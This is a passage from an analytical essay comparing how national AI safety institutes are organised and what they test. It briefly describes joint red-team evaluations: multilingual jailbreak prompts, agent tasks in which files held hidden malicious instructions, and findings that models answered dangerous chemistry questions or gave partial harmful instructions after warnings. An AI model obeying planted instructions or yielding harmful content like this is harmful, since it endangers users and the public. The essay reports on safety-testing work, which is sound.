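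The Cabinet Office's role also extends beyond security. The UK government gave it the lead on AI adoption across the civil service, and the taskforce is supposed to find opportunities for growth. The British testers now have a different minister but still share a parent body with the people promoting AI. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, warned that breaking up the technology department would create uncertainty and a loss of focus, just after the department had recovered from the disruption of being set up.

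### America's institute kept its parent and lost the word "safety"

The American institute has been renamed twice but has always been part of NIST. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

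Despite Lutnick's complaint, security is now a large part of the centre's work. It evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and looks for backdoors in foreign systems. It also has to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and help secure American "dominance" of international standards. These tasks suit a commerce department. But the same department put safety standards first in 2023, so the change of government explains the new wording better than the centre's place in the department does.

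A recent project shows that an institute in a standards agency can closely resemble a security one. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, which it had developed with the centre. Scale's head of policy said that the government had chosen chemistry from the areas related to national security (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered correctly about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. INESIA's work on chemistry is closely related to this project.

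Placement seems to have mattered more for classified work. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge of a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. They only have to consult the Commerce Secretary, through the head of NIST. Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that the centre got no role, although it had been testing models since the Biden administration. It leads unclassified evaluations instead. This is the clearest case of an institute missing out on a job that a body with a security parent might have got, though an imperfect one, because the Treasury isn't an intelligence agency. The same agencies were to design a voluntary testing framework with developers, which the White House finalised in August. It had not published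 the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether the centre had a part in it.

The parent department doesn't always give the orders, either. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd wrote about reports that someone had directed the centre to stop publishing the results of its frontier model tests. He addressed the letter to the National Cyber Director and the President's science policy director, both in the White House, rather than to the Commerce Secretary (Senator Budd's office, 2026). If the reports were right, publication did not stop completely. NIST has since listed a new item on a Chinese model released in August and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps a user do something dangerous. The draft is open for comment until February 2027.

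### What the institutes have tested together

The joint tests run by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes show that institutes with very different parent bodies can do the same work. In the first test, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, one covering fourteen languages. Some of the benchmarks were probably too easy to measure a strong model well. The Network accepted this because it aimed to learn how to run a joint test.

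All four countries took part in the larger multilingual test that followed, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The testers started with 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). They translated these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran them on two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged every answer, and people who knew the language checked its judgments.

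Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, including in widely used languages such as Japanese and Mandarin, but every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking and strongest for intellectual property. In some languages, including Malay and Telugu, a model would give a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. Such answers are easy to misjudge, and Vij and colleagues concluded that the judging model still needed human supervision.

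These results are only indicative. The main figures come from a single run in each language, few people checked most languages, and two models can't represent the whole market. Some translations were also too literal. English names left in a Korean prompt, for example, could change how a model responds.

The shared method is weaker evidence of shared priorities than it looks. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, wrote the guide for human checkers and led the analysis. Only Australia and Japan also ran their own tests, in Mandarin and Japanese. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a critique centred on African projects, classes Kenya's part as "extractive collaboration" because Kenya checked the Kiswahili answers but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. "Extractive" seems harsh for a voluntary exercise in which Kenya wrote its own part of the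 analysis, but the underlying point is sound and also applies to richer members. Canada and France took part in a test that Singapore had largely built, so their participation is weak evidence of what they would have chosen to test themselves.

The members divided the work more evenly in the next exercise, on AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK, whose institute was still in the technology department, led the part on cybersecurity. Seah and colleagues list 158 tasks in Singapore's part, half on each risk. Some tasks asked the agent to do harm. In others, an innocent request led it to a file with hidden malicious instructions, or left out something it needed to know, such as which of two people with the same name should get an email. Refusing a harmless task also counted against the agent.

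Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. France supplied 13 from an existing test environment and, like South Korea, ran its own variation of the test. So France's institute, whose parent body works on security, chose to spend time on fraud, which a consumer regulator would care about at least as much as a security body would.

The Network's research agenda on AI-generated content is another shared project, led by Canada and Australia. The Canadian institute published the agenda in July 2025, the month it hosted a meeting in Vancouver where members settled the Network's priorities and governance. Canada and Australia have similar parent departments, but that may not explain their partnership, since Singapore and France also work on the subject. The countries are concerned about different harms, such as fake evidence in court for Canada and foreign influence campaigns for France.

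Australia joined the multilingual test and the content agenda before it had an institute, so creating the institute cannot explain its involvement in either. For the test, Australian officials relied on researchers at Data61, CSIRO's digital research arm, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

### Other explanations for the differences

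The research bodies each country already had explain its institute's form better than the parent department does. Canada, France and Singapore each built on existing organisations. Australia fits this pattern less well. It could have designated Data61 as its institute, much as Singapore did with its university centre, but it set up a branch of officials instead. Perhaps the government mainly wanted someone to coordinate other agencies, which is hard to do from a laboratory.

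The language used to describe the institutes partly reflects when they were founded. Canada launched its institute when governments still spoke mostly about safety, while France and Australia launched theirs as the emphasis moved to adoption and security. The British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names within four months of each other, under different governments and parent departments, which suggests a common political mood. But the founding date is a poor guide to an institute's tasks, since Australia founded its institute last and gave it one of the broadest remits.

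An institute's budget matters most for how deeply it can test. The British institute has far more money than any of the four and does the most thorough work. The think tank IFP puts the American centre's operating budget at US$15 million and argues that this is too little for its tasks. An institute with less than that has good reasons to share tests, pay outsiders or concentrate on advice. But the Canadian and Australian institutes have budgets of roughly similar size and use them differently, so budget cannot explain the main contrast between them.

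Ministers' individual decisions explain sudden changes in an institute's work well. Kyle and Lutnick each gave an existing institute a new name and emphasis, and Evan Solomon assigned the Canadian institute a review of OpenAI after a shooting. A minister's influence is hard to separate from the parent department's, since a minister usually runs the department. But a department's purpose tends to last after its minister leaves, while these tasks came from particular people reacting to particular events.

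International agreements account for what the institutes have in common. According to *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)*, Canada set up its institute in direct response to commitments it made at Bletchley Park. "Commitments" may be too strong a word for what governments said there, but the summits gave them a model to follow and a group to join. The agreements let each government choose the parent department, so they do not explain why the four institutes differ so much internally.

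### What four cases can establish

Four cases are enough to show that the parent department alone doesn't determine what an institute does. Canada and Australia both placed their institutes in industry departments, but the two institutes differ. Security work doesn't require a security department either, since the American centre measures chemical dangers from inside a standards agency.

These cases cannot separate the parent department's effect from other causes. Governments probably chose the parents for the same reasons that they chose the tasks. A government that sees AI mainly as an economic matter will tend to put its institute in an industry department and also make economic arguments for it, so the department may appear to cause what the government's view of AI caused. France's security parent also had a cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, attached to it, and there is no French institute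 without ANSSI for comparison.

Comparing publications probably understates the parent department's influence, because published work includes only the projects that nobody stopped. If a department quietly discouraged a test or delayed a report, the institute would look more independent than it was. Released documents help only a little, since Australian officials blacked out much of what they released.

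Comparative research has not gone much further. Araujo, Fort and Guest compared only the first three institutes in October 2024, before Canada, France or Australia had launched one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* covers more useful questions than which department an evaluator belongs to: who controls an evaluation, what access the testers have, whether the methods are adequate, and whether a partner can repeat the work. The paper does not study national institutes, and several of the answers for these four are still not public.

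Britain may provide the best test over the next few years, because an established institute whose topics are known has just moved to a new parent, the Cabinet Office. If its topics change while the risks and the budget stay much the same, the new parent will be a likely cause. But it will be hard to tell the department's influence from that of the Prime Minister, who moved the institute there and can change its work directly.
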